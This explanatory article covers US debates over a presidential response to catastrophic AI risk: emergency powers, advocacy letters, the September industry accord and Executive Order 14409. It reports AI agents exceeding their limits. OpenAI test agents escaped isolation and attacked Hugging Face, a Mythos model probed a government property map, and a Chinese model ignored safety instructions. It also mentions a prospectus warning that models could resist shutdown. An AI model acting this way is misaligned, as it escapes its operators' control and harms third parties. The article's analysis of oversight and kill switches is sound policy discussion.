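# Calls for a US Presidential Response to Catastrophic AI Risk: Laboratory Inspection, Emergency Powers and National Preparedness

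## What a presidential response to AI risk means

A presidential response to AI risk is action by the president of the United States to keep the most capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe, or to limit the damage if they do. Since spring 2026, advocacy groups, lawmakers and some AI developers have called for such a response. President Donald Trump has rejected most of what they ask for, and his administration relies mainly on voluntary review and on companies policing themselves. The calls ask the president to take quite different actions, and a legal power that suits one may be useless for another.

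### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified in early 2025 would not qualify now. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. "Laboratory" is the industry's term, but it is slightly misleading because these are software businesses, and much of what an inspector would want to see is stored on servers.

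Internal deployment is a laboratory's own use of a model before any public release, whether or not the model is later released. Leading US companies have begun using their most advanced models to train new ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A safety rule that applied only once a product went on sale would cover neither use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signatories asked the Senate on 16 September for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

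Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass casualties or nationwide damage. Many harms from AI fall outside this definition. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion article, cites a study in which a language model underrated the urgency of 52 percent of medical emergencies in a structured test. Such errors could kill people, but they are a matter for medical product regulators. The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) sorts the larger hazards into weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

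The clearest example of a catastrophic cyberattack is one that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* cites Axios reporting that top executives at AI companies expect an attack of this kind, possibly within six to twelve months. This is a second-hand account of private expectations, so the dates deserve little weight. The scale is easier to believe, because in 2024, two years before the current models, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a billing and technology company, disrupted payments and care nationwide and affected about 193 million people, according to The Progressive.

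In the biological case, a person uses a model to make a dangerous pathogen. The White House's own AI Action Plan warns that AI could open new ways to synthesize pathogens, and The Progressive describes the danger as near-future rather than present.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. Milder forms of this misbehaviour already appear in tests. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5, when given the task of identifying the location in a photo, tried to get into a local government's property map to check its guesses. A catastrophic version would be a large group of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) spreading across computers that their operators do not control. Anthropic's draft share prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, warns investors that the company's models could "resist shutdown",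 according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Lawyers include even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that the company takes the possibility seriously enough to tell investors.

### What a president can do alone

Without a new law, a president can direct federal agencies, use powers that Congress has already delegated, and declare a national emergency.

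An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. A president can use one to have them test models, share intelligence or change what they buy, but it binds private companies only where a statute or the Constitution allows. The next president can also revoke it. Some orders barely affect companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), for example, announced an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

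Delegated powers reach further because a statute can bind a company directly. The president can use some of them without an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) cites the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct and question industry for national defense. Other powers become available only when the president declares a national emergency.

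The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how the president declares a national emergency. *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the steps. The president must specifically declare the emergency, send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He must also name the provisions of law under which he or his officials will act, and nobody may use the emergency powers until he does. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The office also concluded that this procedure applies even where a statute mentions a "national emergency" without saying that anyone has to declare one, unless Congress has exempted that statute.

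Before Congress adopted the naming requirement in 1976, a single proclamation activated all emergency powers at once. A Senate committee found in 1973 that four emergencies were still in effect, the oldest dating from the bank closures of 1933, and that some 470 provisions gave the executive extraordinary authority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can now end an emergency early by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. An emergency does not suspend the Constitution, except as the habeas corpus clause permits, and courts can review the president's use of emergency powers.

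A declaration of national emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has granted in specific statutes, but it creates no general power to deal with the danger. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares an emergency, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. Many have little to do with computing. The examples in the Justice Department's opinion include calling up reserve units, ordering retired Coast Guard officers back to duty and waiving rules on the use of farmland.

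A president could very probably declare an emergency over AI, but what he would gain is much less certain. As the Brennan Center points out in its overview of these powers, the Act places no limit on what qualifies beyond the word "emergency" itself, and presidents routinely renew their declarations. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block certain foreign-linked transactions in a declared emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute does not authorize tariffs, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. The declarations could not supply a power that the statute lacked. In an AI emergency, a laboratory's lawyers would likewise ask which of the named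 provisions lets officials enter the building or switch off the model.

If no statute fits, the president has only the Constitution to rely on. The leading case on that is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman, who had ordered his commerce secretary to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. The government had defended the order as necessary to avert a "national catastrophe", in the words of the Court's opinion (Black, 1952).

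Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, has shaped the law more than the majority's. Jackson held that a president's authority is greatest when he acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and the outcome is uncertain. His authority is lowest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951* explains that Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category.

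Congress has so far refrained from imposing rules on AI, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A president who sent inspectors into a laboratory without statutory authority would therefore be acting in the zone of twilight at best. A court might find his authority weaker still if it read the failure of AI bills as a decision by Congress to withhold the power, though silence is weaker evidence of that than a vote. The steel case also suggests that sincere alarm about a catastrophe would not be enough to make the inspection lawful.

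### Four actions that the debate runs together

"Doing something about AI" covers at least four separate actions. They call on different laws and fail in different ways.

Learning what a laboratory has means finding out which models exist, what they can do and what went wrong in testing. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption, after AI companies privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, adds that an official declined to name the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported their findings promptly. The arrangement worked, as far as outsiders can tell, but it depended on the companies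 noticing the problem and reporting it.

Inspecting a laboratory means sending examiners in to look at its models, records, security and staff practices. They can check what the company has reported and sometimes find what it missed. It matters who appoints them. Under the accord six companies signed at the White House in September, the companies hire their own auditors. A House bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would place independent government auditors inside the laboratories, the Los Angeles Times reported.

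The same bill includes a federal "kill switch" to shut down agents in an emergency, which is a different power from inspection. Restricting a model can mean limiting who uses it, delaying its release, or stopping its training or operation. An examiner who finds something alarming but has no authority to restrict the model can only report it. The reverse problem, which gets less attention, is that an official who can order a shutdown needs someone inside the company, or a very candid company, to know when to order one.

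National preparedness involves hospitals, banks, utilities and state governments more than AI laboratories. It covers plans, exercises, reporting channels and protective measures, such as the change in encryption that the NSA wants. Much of it requires no power over AI companies, because a president can direct federal agencies to plan. It would also help protect the country against a dangerous model developed abroad, where American inspectors could not go.

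Trump wrote in September that his administration already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He did not say which of these actions he had in mind. The power to prosecute a company after an attack, for example, does not give officials the right to examine its models beforehand.

### Events from January 2025 to December 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight, which had required some developers to report to the government. The administration's website, under the title *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the orders that followed, including one launching a "Genesis Mission" on 24 November 2025 and one on a national policy framework on 11 December 2025.

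In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought a marked advance in capability. In May METR, an independent evaluator, added the model to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR found that, half the time, the model completed tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. It could give only this lower bound because its tests aren't reliable much beyond about that length. On 2 June Trump signed a fuller order of his own, "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", more than 16 months after revoking Biden's, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026).

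The incident that dominated the rest of the year was an attack between 11 and 13 July on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 sets out this sequence. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they reached the open internet. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents took part in the test and some 700 joined the attack. By the definitions used here, this was a loss of control, though well short of a catastrophe. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the incident.

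On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a rival laboratory, backed him that weekend, and Altman asked the government to help with international coordination.

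Trump rejected the warnings two days later. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and argued that limits would give China the lead. Vice President JD Vance doubted the companies' motives, telling reporters that the industry's pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", the Associated Press reported. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that companies frightened by their own models should slow down and stop pretending that they needed permission. He is right that any single company can slow down on its own, but no company can inspect or restrain its competitors, so his argument is weaker against a danger that may come from whichever laboratory takes the least care.

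On 29 September, the administration issued the order on terminology and unveiled its accord with the industry. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In October, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

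According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the November midterms gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Trump can still block an AI bill unless many Republicans vote to override.

The NSA then issued its encryption warning on 2 December. The next day, members of the task force met the accord's signatories, who agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to aim to have independent board committees first review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

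## Who is asking the president to act, and for what

AI-safety organizations, conservative activists who support Trump, members of Congress and the heads of two frontier laboratories have all called for federal action. Many of them want the government to test models before release or to make companies disclose more, and some want development stopped. Nobody in the letters and speeches described here asks for rapid inspection, in which government-appointed examiners enter a laboratory within hours or days, although one letter comes close.

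### Demands made before the Hugging Face attack

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that focuses on advanced AI, submitted its proposal for Trump's AI Action Plan on 14 March 2025. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) calls for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those that improve or copy themselves. Van Beek had advised Senator John Thune, now the majority leader, for 20 years, and he tailored the proposal to the president by opening with a chapter on protecting the presidency from losing power to an uncontrolled AI.

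Van Beek also wanted federal regulations to require every advanced system to have an off-switch that automatically halts it as soon as it behaves dangerously, after which only a person can restart it. For the most capable systems, he wanted a dead-man's switch, which stops the system unless someone keeps renewing permission for it to run. He proposed that the chips running the most sensitive models shut down if they stop receiving signals from authorized servers or detect that they have left an approved area.

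An automatic off-switch works only if something detects the dangerous behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so such a switch might never have tripped. A dead-man's switch depends less on detection, but somebody still has to decide when to withhold the renewal that keeps the system running.

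For emergencies, Van Beek asked for regular contact between the government and the laboratories, and perhaps an office in the National Security Council to track the most advanced systems. The intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, civilian agencies and industry would together set up "alert and emergency response mechanisms". He described these in a single sentence, without explaining who would alert whom or what they would do next. He also did not name a statute that would let the president impose the moratorium or the off-switches.

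In May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, some of Trump's own supporters made a similar demand. Humans First, a conservative group led by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organized an open letter asking him for an executive order that would make safety testing mandatory before companies release frontier models. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and dozens of pastors and regional activists signed it, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They argued that companies cannot police themselves, and that a model able to help design a bioweapon deserves as much scrutiny as nuclear material or a new aircraft.

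The comparison is a good argument for testing, but it gives little support for testing by executive order, because federal agencies license nuclear material and certify aircraft under laws that Congress passed. The Decoder's account of the letter mentions no comparable law for AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a much more detailed plan on 11 May, in a letter that its president, Brad Carson, signed alone. Carson welcomed reports that the administration intended to screen frontier models before release. He suggested that the administration review developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or frontier developers that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. He preferred to choose companies rather than models because any threshold based on a model's technical features soon goes out of date.

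The administration was then focused on hacking. Carson wanted it to also cover at least chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and to consider several other dangers, such as models that copy themselves or undermine oversight.

He proposed three ways to enforce the reviews without waiting for Congress:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, would develop test methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats.
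- Federal agencies would give contracts only to companies that had completed the tests and received a green light for release.
- Laboratories would have to report on cyber and weapons risks under Title VII of the DPA.

Only the reporting duty would bind a company that does not want federal contracts, and it would give officials information but no power to stop a release. The contract condition could matter a great deal to a company that sells to the military but hardly at all to one that relies on consumer subscriptions. The test methods are not binding on their own. Carson recognized at least some of these limits, warning that the next administration could easily reverse an order and urging Trump to work with Congress on an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

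His plan also relied on CAISI being able to do the work. In June, Dean Ball, a former White House AI staffer who was about to join OpenAI, gave reasons to doubt that it could in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He wrote that senior officials had fired CAISI's new head within days of his hiring, and that its other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared.

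Carson also asked that companies report serious incidents and near misses whether or not they had released the model, because unauthorized users had already gained access to Mythos. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which strengthened the case for his request. Humans First's main demand, a rule requiring tests before release, would not have prevented that attack, because it began during a test.

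### After the attack

On 30 July Carson wrote to Trump again, this time with 14 co-signatories, urging the administration to investigate the attack "with the support of independent auditors" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The investigators would establish how the breach happened, whether the existing safeguards and reporting channels were adequate, and what would prevent a repeat. The signatories wanted the findings to lead to executive action: rules on disclosing what laboratories' internal models can do, proper evaluation before deployment, and oversight of the release of dangerous systems.

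This is the closest any of the calls comes to demanding laboratory inspection, but it concerns a single past incident. The signatories set no deadline and did not say which agency would lead or what would happen if OpenAI refused to admit the auditors. OpenAI might well have cooperated, since the signatories credited it with reporting the incident diligently. But they cited no legal power to compel a less forthcoming company.

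The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since opened a different kind of inquiry, investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. That would give officials part of what the July signatories wanted, though lawyers looking for deception may not ask the questions a technical auditor would.

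By September the campaigners had turned to Congress. In the coalition letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Senate leaders for binding standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. In November four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a judge to freeze the development of increasingly advanced models, according to a press statement reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*. Two of the groups, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, had been represented on the July letter. The campaigners were clearly no longer relying on Trump, though this doesn't prove that they had given up on him.

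In November, outages disrupted banking, air travel and email. Lawmakers called on Trump to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era body, to examine the outages and recommend protections. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Trump said he wasn't worried, and that his administration denied that the outages were major coordinated cyberattacks.

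The Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) asked Trump for something much more to his liking, a second voluntary accord. Each developer would promise to use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve customers and researchers, which would leave less for building AI systems that improve themselves. The column argued that Trump would need no new agency because the evaluators "already embedded" under the September accord could check compliance. That claim was premature, since in December the companies were still promising to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year.

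The heads of the laboratories want more than this, much of it from lawmakers. On 30 November Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, and for mandatory embedded evaluators. Hours later, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

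### Sanders and the "national emergency"

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, used the strongest language of anyone in Congress. On Wednesday 2 December 2026, he told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Giella dates the speech to Tuesday, but Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) both date it to Wednesday, and the latter reproduces a post by Sanders dated 2 December.

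Sanders's speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency. He does not seem to have asked Donald Trump to declare one. According to a subheading in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, he called on Trump to act, but in every passage the magazine quotes, he asks Congress to act. The confusion may come from his line "But you know what, Mr. President? I would rather be safe than sorry."

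Senators use the title "President" for whoever is presiding over the chamber. In the Congressional Record (2026) for 25 February, the presiding officer recognizes the senator from Vermont, who begins an earlier speech on AI with "Mr. President". In the Congressional Record (2025) for 8 December, during Trump's presidency, Senator McCormick of Pennsylvania addresses the chair as "Madam President".

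Sanders wants a law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, and suspend other advanced AI development until new safety rules exist. Gioino notes that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and that no vote followed the speech. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

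To support his case, Sanders said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also cited the November outages, but they are weaker evidence because the administration denies that they were a major coordinated attack.

Sanders said that if a restaurant made its customers sick, the health department would come in and shut it down. This comparison is more useful for thinking about inspection than the word "emergency", because the law lets health officers both enter the kitchen and close the restaurant. No federal official has a comparable job at a frontier laboratory, and declaring an emergency would not create one.

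### The demands compared

In the table, the trigger is the event or condition that would set the measure in motion.

| Call and addressee | Action sought | Mandatory or voluntary | Trigger | Authority cited | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Beek, to the White House science office, March 2025 | Moratorium, off-switches, alert and emergency mechanisms | Mandatory for companies | Potential to escape control; dangerous behaviour for the off-switch | No statute for the moratorium or off-switches | Future of Life Institute |
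| Humans First, to Trump, May 2026, as reported by The Decoder | Safety tests | Mandatory | Planned release of a frontier model | Executive order; no statute reported | Kremer, Bannon, other conservatives, pastors, AI-safety advocates |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, to Trump, 11 May 2026 | Review before release, incident reports | Mandatory reporting; tests as a condition of federal contracts | Planned release by a developer above the spending or revenue threshold | Federal contracting and DPA Title VII | Carson alone |
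| Americans for Responsible Innovation, to Trump, 30 July 2026 | Investigation with independent auditors, then executive rules | Not stated for the investigation; binding rules to follow | The Hugging Face attack | The June executive order; no statute | 15 people, most from advocacy and research groups |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, to the Senate, 16 September 2026 | Government-set standards and independent audits | Mandatory | Internal or external deployment | New legislation | Coalition of advocacy groups |
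| Townhall, to Trump, November 2026 | 75 percent of computing power for outside users | Voluntary | None; a standing commitment | None needed | One columnist |
| Amodei, to Congress, 30 November 2026, as reported by The Business Times | Power to halt development, risk assessments, embedded evaluators | Mandatory | For a halt, a model too powerful to contain easily | New legislation | Amodei alone |
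| Sanders, to Congress, 2 December 2026, as reported by Gioino | Ban on superintelligence, pause on other advanced AI | Mandatory | None; immediate | New legislation | Sanders; Casar on the bill |

Fewer people are behind these letters than their number suggests. Van Beek, who wrote the 2025 proposal, also signed the Humans First letter, and a colleague of his signed the July letter. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed both the Humans First and July letters, and his group then joined the Senate letter and the lawsuit. Still, few causes bring Steve Bannon and Public Citizen even close to agreement, and that breadth is probably more persuasive in Washington than another list of experts would be.

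Only Carson's May letter names a statute under which the president could force a laboratory to act. The other authors either leave the legal question to Trump's lawyers or want Congress to write a new law. This is a serious gap because Trump doesn't want to act, and their letters have no answer if his staff say he lacks the power.

### The administration's case and the race with China

Trump's officials argue that the government already has the tools it needs. Trump and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson say they will strictly enforce existing law against bad conduct, and Trump praised the September accord as "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts. At the United Nations, he said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Mint's *AI national security threat* reported.

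The strongest argument for voluntary commitments is speed. Federal agencies take years to write rules, while the models change every few months. Hyperdimensional's Ball, who thinks the catastrophic risks are real, wrote in June that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. A president can get six companies to sign a page of commitments in an afternoon and ask them to revise it when the technology changes. On this view, a binding rule would hold American companies to an outdated test while their Chinese competitors carried on.

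The accord has been slower in practice than this suggests, because its timetable lets three months pass before anyone independent looks at anything.

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical account, explains that the administration sees American technological primacy as a matter of national security and therefore considers slowing American development a strategic danger. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, reaches the same policy for a more pessimistic reason. He thinks Americans no longer share the morality that regulation would require, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small.

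The China argument is stronger against measures that would delay American developers for longer. A permanent ban would give up the American lead unless China agreed to one too. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, which would also set them back significantly. He calls even his own company's six-week delay in training a new model "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ball adds that developers recover much of the cost of a model in the first few months after release, so long government tests would leave them less money for the next one.

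An investigation of a past attack, or a duty to report dangerous test results, would cause very little delay, so Trump's objection is much weaker against these measures. They make up a large part of what Americans for Responsible Innovation asked him for.

Another reply accepts the administration's aim of winning the race and argues that poor security could lose it. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that make up a trained system. If so, it has fuller access to those models than the US government does. That is a suspicion, but Mint reports that a court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. If China can copy the results, faster American development helps China too, and examiners who checked a laboratory's security would be protecting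 the American lead. Kremer, of Humans First, makes a version of this argument when she says that a country that wants the advantage in AI has to put national security first.

None of this deals with a dangerous model built in China. The security firm Irregular found that a model from the Chinese company Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored safety instructions. The administration can fairly cite this as a limit of inspecting US laboratories, but winning the AI race with China would not protect hospitals, banks and utilities from such a model either.

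Voters seem willing to accept some delay. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. The figure probably overstates their willingness, because people can answer a poll without living with the delay.

### The "hoax" claim

Trump's "hoax" remark in September was about the idea that AI will destroy humanity. This is the hardest of the risks to test. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this risk, says that the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance at about 10 percent. Sanders told the Senate that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts it at 10 to 20 percent. These figures are weaker than they look because they are informed judgments about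 something that has never happened. A sceptic can reasonably give them little weight, but would need unusual confidence to treat the risk as zero.

Most of the requests to Trump would make sense even if he were right about extinction. Carson's priorities in May were hacking and weapons, and the signatories in July were responding to an attack that had already happened.

The administration's conduct suggests that it takes these nearer dangers seriously. Ball recalls that in late 2025 a leaked draft executive order dismissed the catastrophic potential of AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". By late June 2026, he writes, the government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and it appeared to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. Ball complains that nobody, including the officials, knew what standard a company had to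 meet. Trump has since made Jay Clayton responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term. The disagreement with Trump is therefore narrower than his language implies, and is mostly about whether the government should restrict companies under published, binding rules or case by case.

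Gordon Johnston of West Valley City, Utah, answered the "hoax" claim in a letter to The Salt Lake Tribune, *The top three AI leaders issue warnings about the technology* (2026). He wrote that it would be the first hoax in history in which three business leaders secretly planned to make less money. His joke assumes that regulation would cost them money, which many critics of the companies doubt.

### Would the rules protect the largest developers?

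Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules they have to follow. In AI, the worry is that safety rules will keep out small developers, which cannot afford the lawyers, auditors and months of testing that large ones can. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger in AI, because he expects AI to eventually filter most of the information people receive.

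Some people outside the administration and its allies share this suspicion. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, as reported in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Amodei's recent behaviour only partly fits the theory. He delayed his own company's next model, and a 60-to-90-day wait before using new models to train their successors would most affect whichever company had the best model. Both would be odd ways to protect a company from competitors. But Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 percent on the day he announced the delay. They were recovering from a fall the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

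The campaigners have tried to avoid this problem. Carson chose his thresholds of $100 million and $500 million so that "small tech" would face no new duties. He also asked that the government's experts include independent researchers, and that officials not review a company while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with it. Van Beek wanted tougher antitrust enforcement alongside his safety rules. These proposals would protect a start-up reasonably well but would do less for a well-funded challenger, which would take on the same duties as OpenAI as soon as its spending passed the threshold.

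Who should write the safety standard is a harder question, and people who favour oversight disagree about it. The groups behind the September letter to the Senate want the government to write it, because they do not trust the companies to make their own rules. Ball would start from the laboratories' own safety frameworks, since he thinks nobody else is yet in a position to write better ones. Private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, would check that the companies follow them. He doubts that federal agencies could pay the necessary experts or obtain computing power quickly enough. He accepts the criticism that the auditors would be checking companies against their own promises, but hopes they would learn enough inside the laboratories to improve the standards within a few years.

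Ball is probably right about where the expertise is today. That is a reason for the government to hire or borrow experts, but it does not settle who should have the final say. The fear of capture also counts against the policy Trump has chosen. Under the September accord, six of the industry's largest companies write their own controls, hire the auditors who check them, and face no legal penalty if they fall short.

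## Existing federal policy on frontier AI

In December 2026, federal policy on frontier AI consisted mainly of an executive order and a presidential memorandum from June, testing agreements between the Commerce Department and some developers, the September accord, and the task force under Jay Clayton. All relied on companies choosing to cooperate.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a way for developers to show models with strong hacking abilities to the government before releasing them. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in May, after it had already invited top AI executives. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, rather than the 90 in the May draft, a change that favoured the companies. Some industry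 officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The review applies to what the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), calls a "covered frontier model", which is one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. Trump gave his officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

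This category differs from the ordinary meaning of "frontier model". It could cover a small model built specially for hacking, but it would not cover a leading general-purpose model that was mediocre at hacking, even if that model could help someone make a pathogen. Brad Carson had asked Trump in May to include biological and chemical weapons in the review, but the order leaves them out.

For a developer that takes part, the process has four steps:

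1. The developer asks the government whether a model, which may still be in development, is covered. It has to ask because the benchmarking process is classified, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* warns developers.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property.
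3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The aim is partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.
4. The developer releases the model more widely. The order sets no date or condition for this.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which is before its public release. This design is sensible for hacking risks because it could give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same model. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials its model on Monday and sent it to partners on Friday would still be within the terms of the order.

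The 30-day period never begins if a laboratory keeps a model for its own use rather than releasing it, although the laboratory may ask about the model during development. The review system was not due until about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and even if it had been operating, it would probably not have covered the internal test in which the attack began.

The order is vague about who examines the model. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", while the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the system, with advice from several other offices. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the NSA as administering the benchmarks and calls it significant that an intelligence agency leads the evaluation of commercial AI. The NSA is well qualified to judge a model's hacking ability because it breaks into foreign networks. That work also gives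 it an interest in using these models, as well as guarding against them.

Participation under the order is voluntary, and developers that decline face no penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to detect dangers. The order also gives officials no power to delay a release based on what they find.

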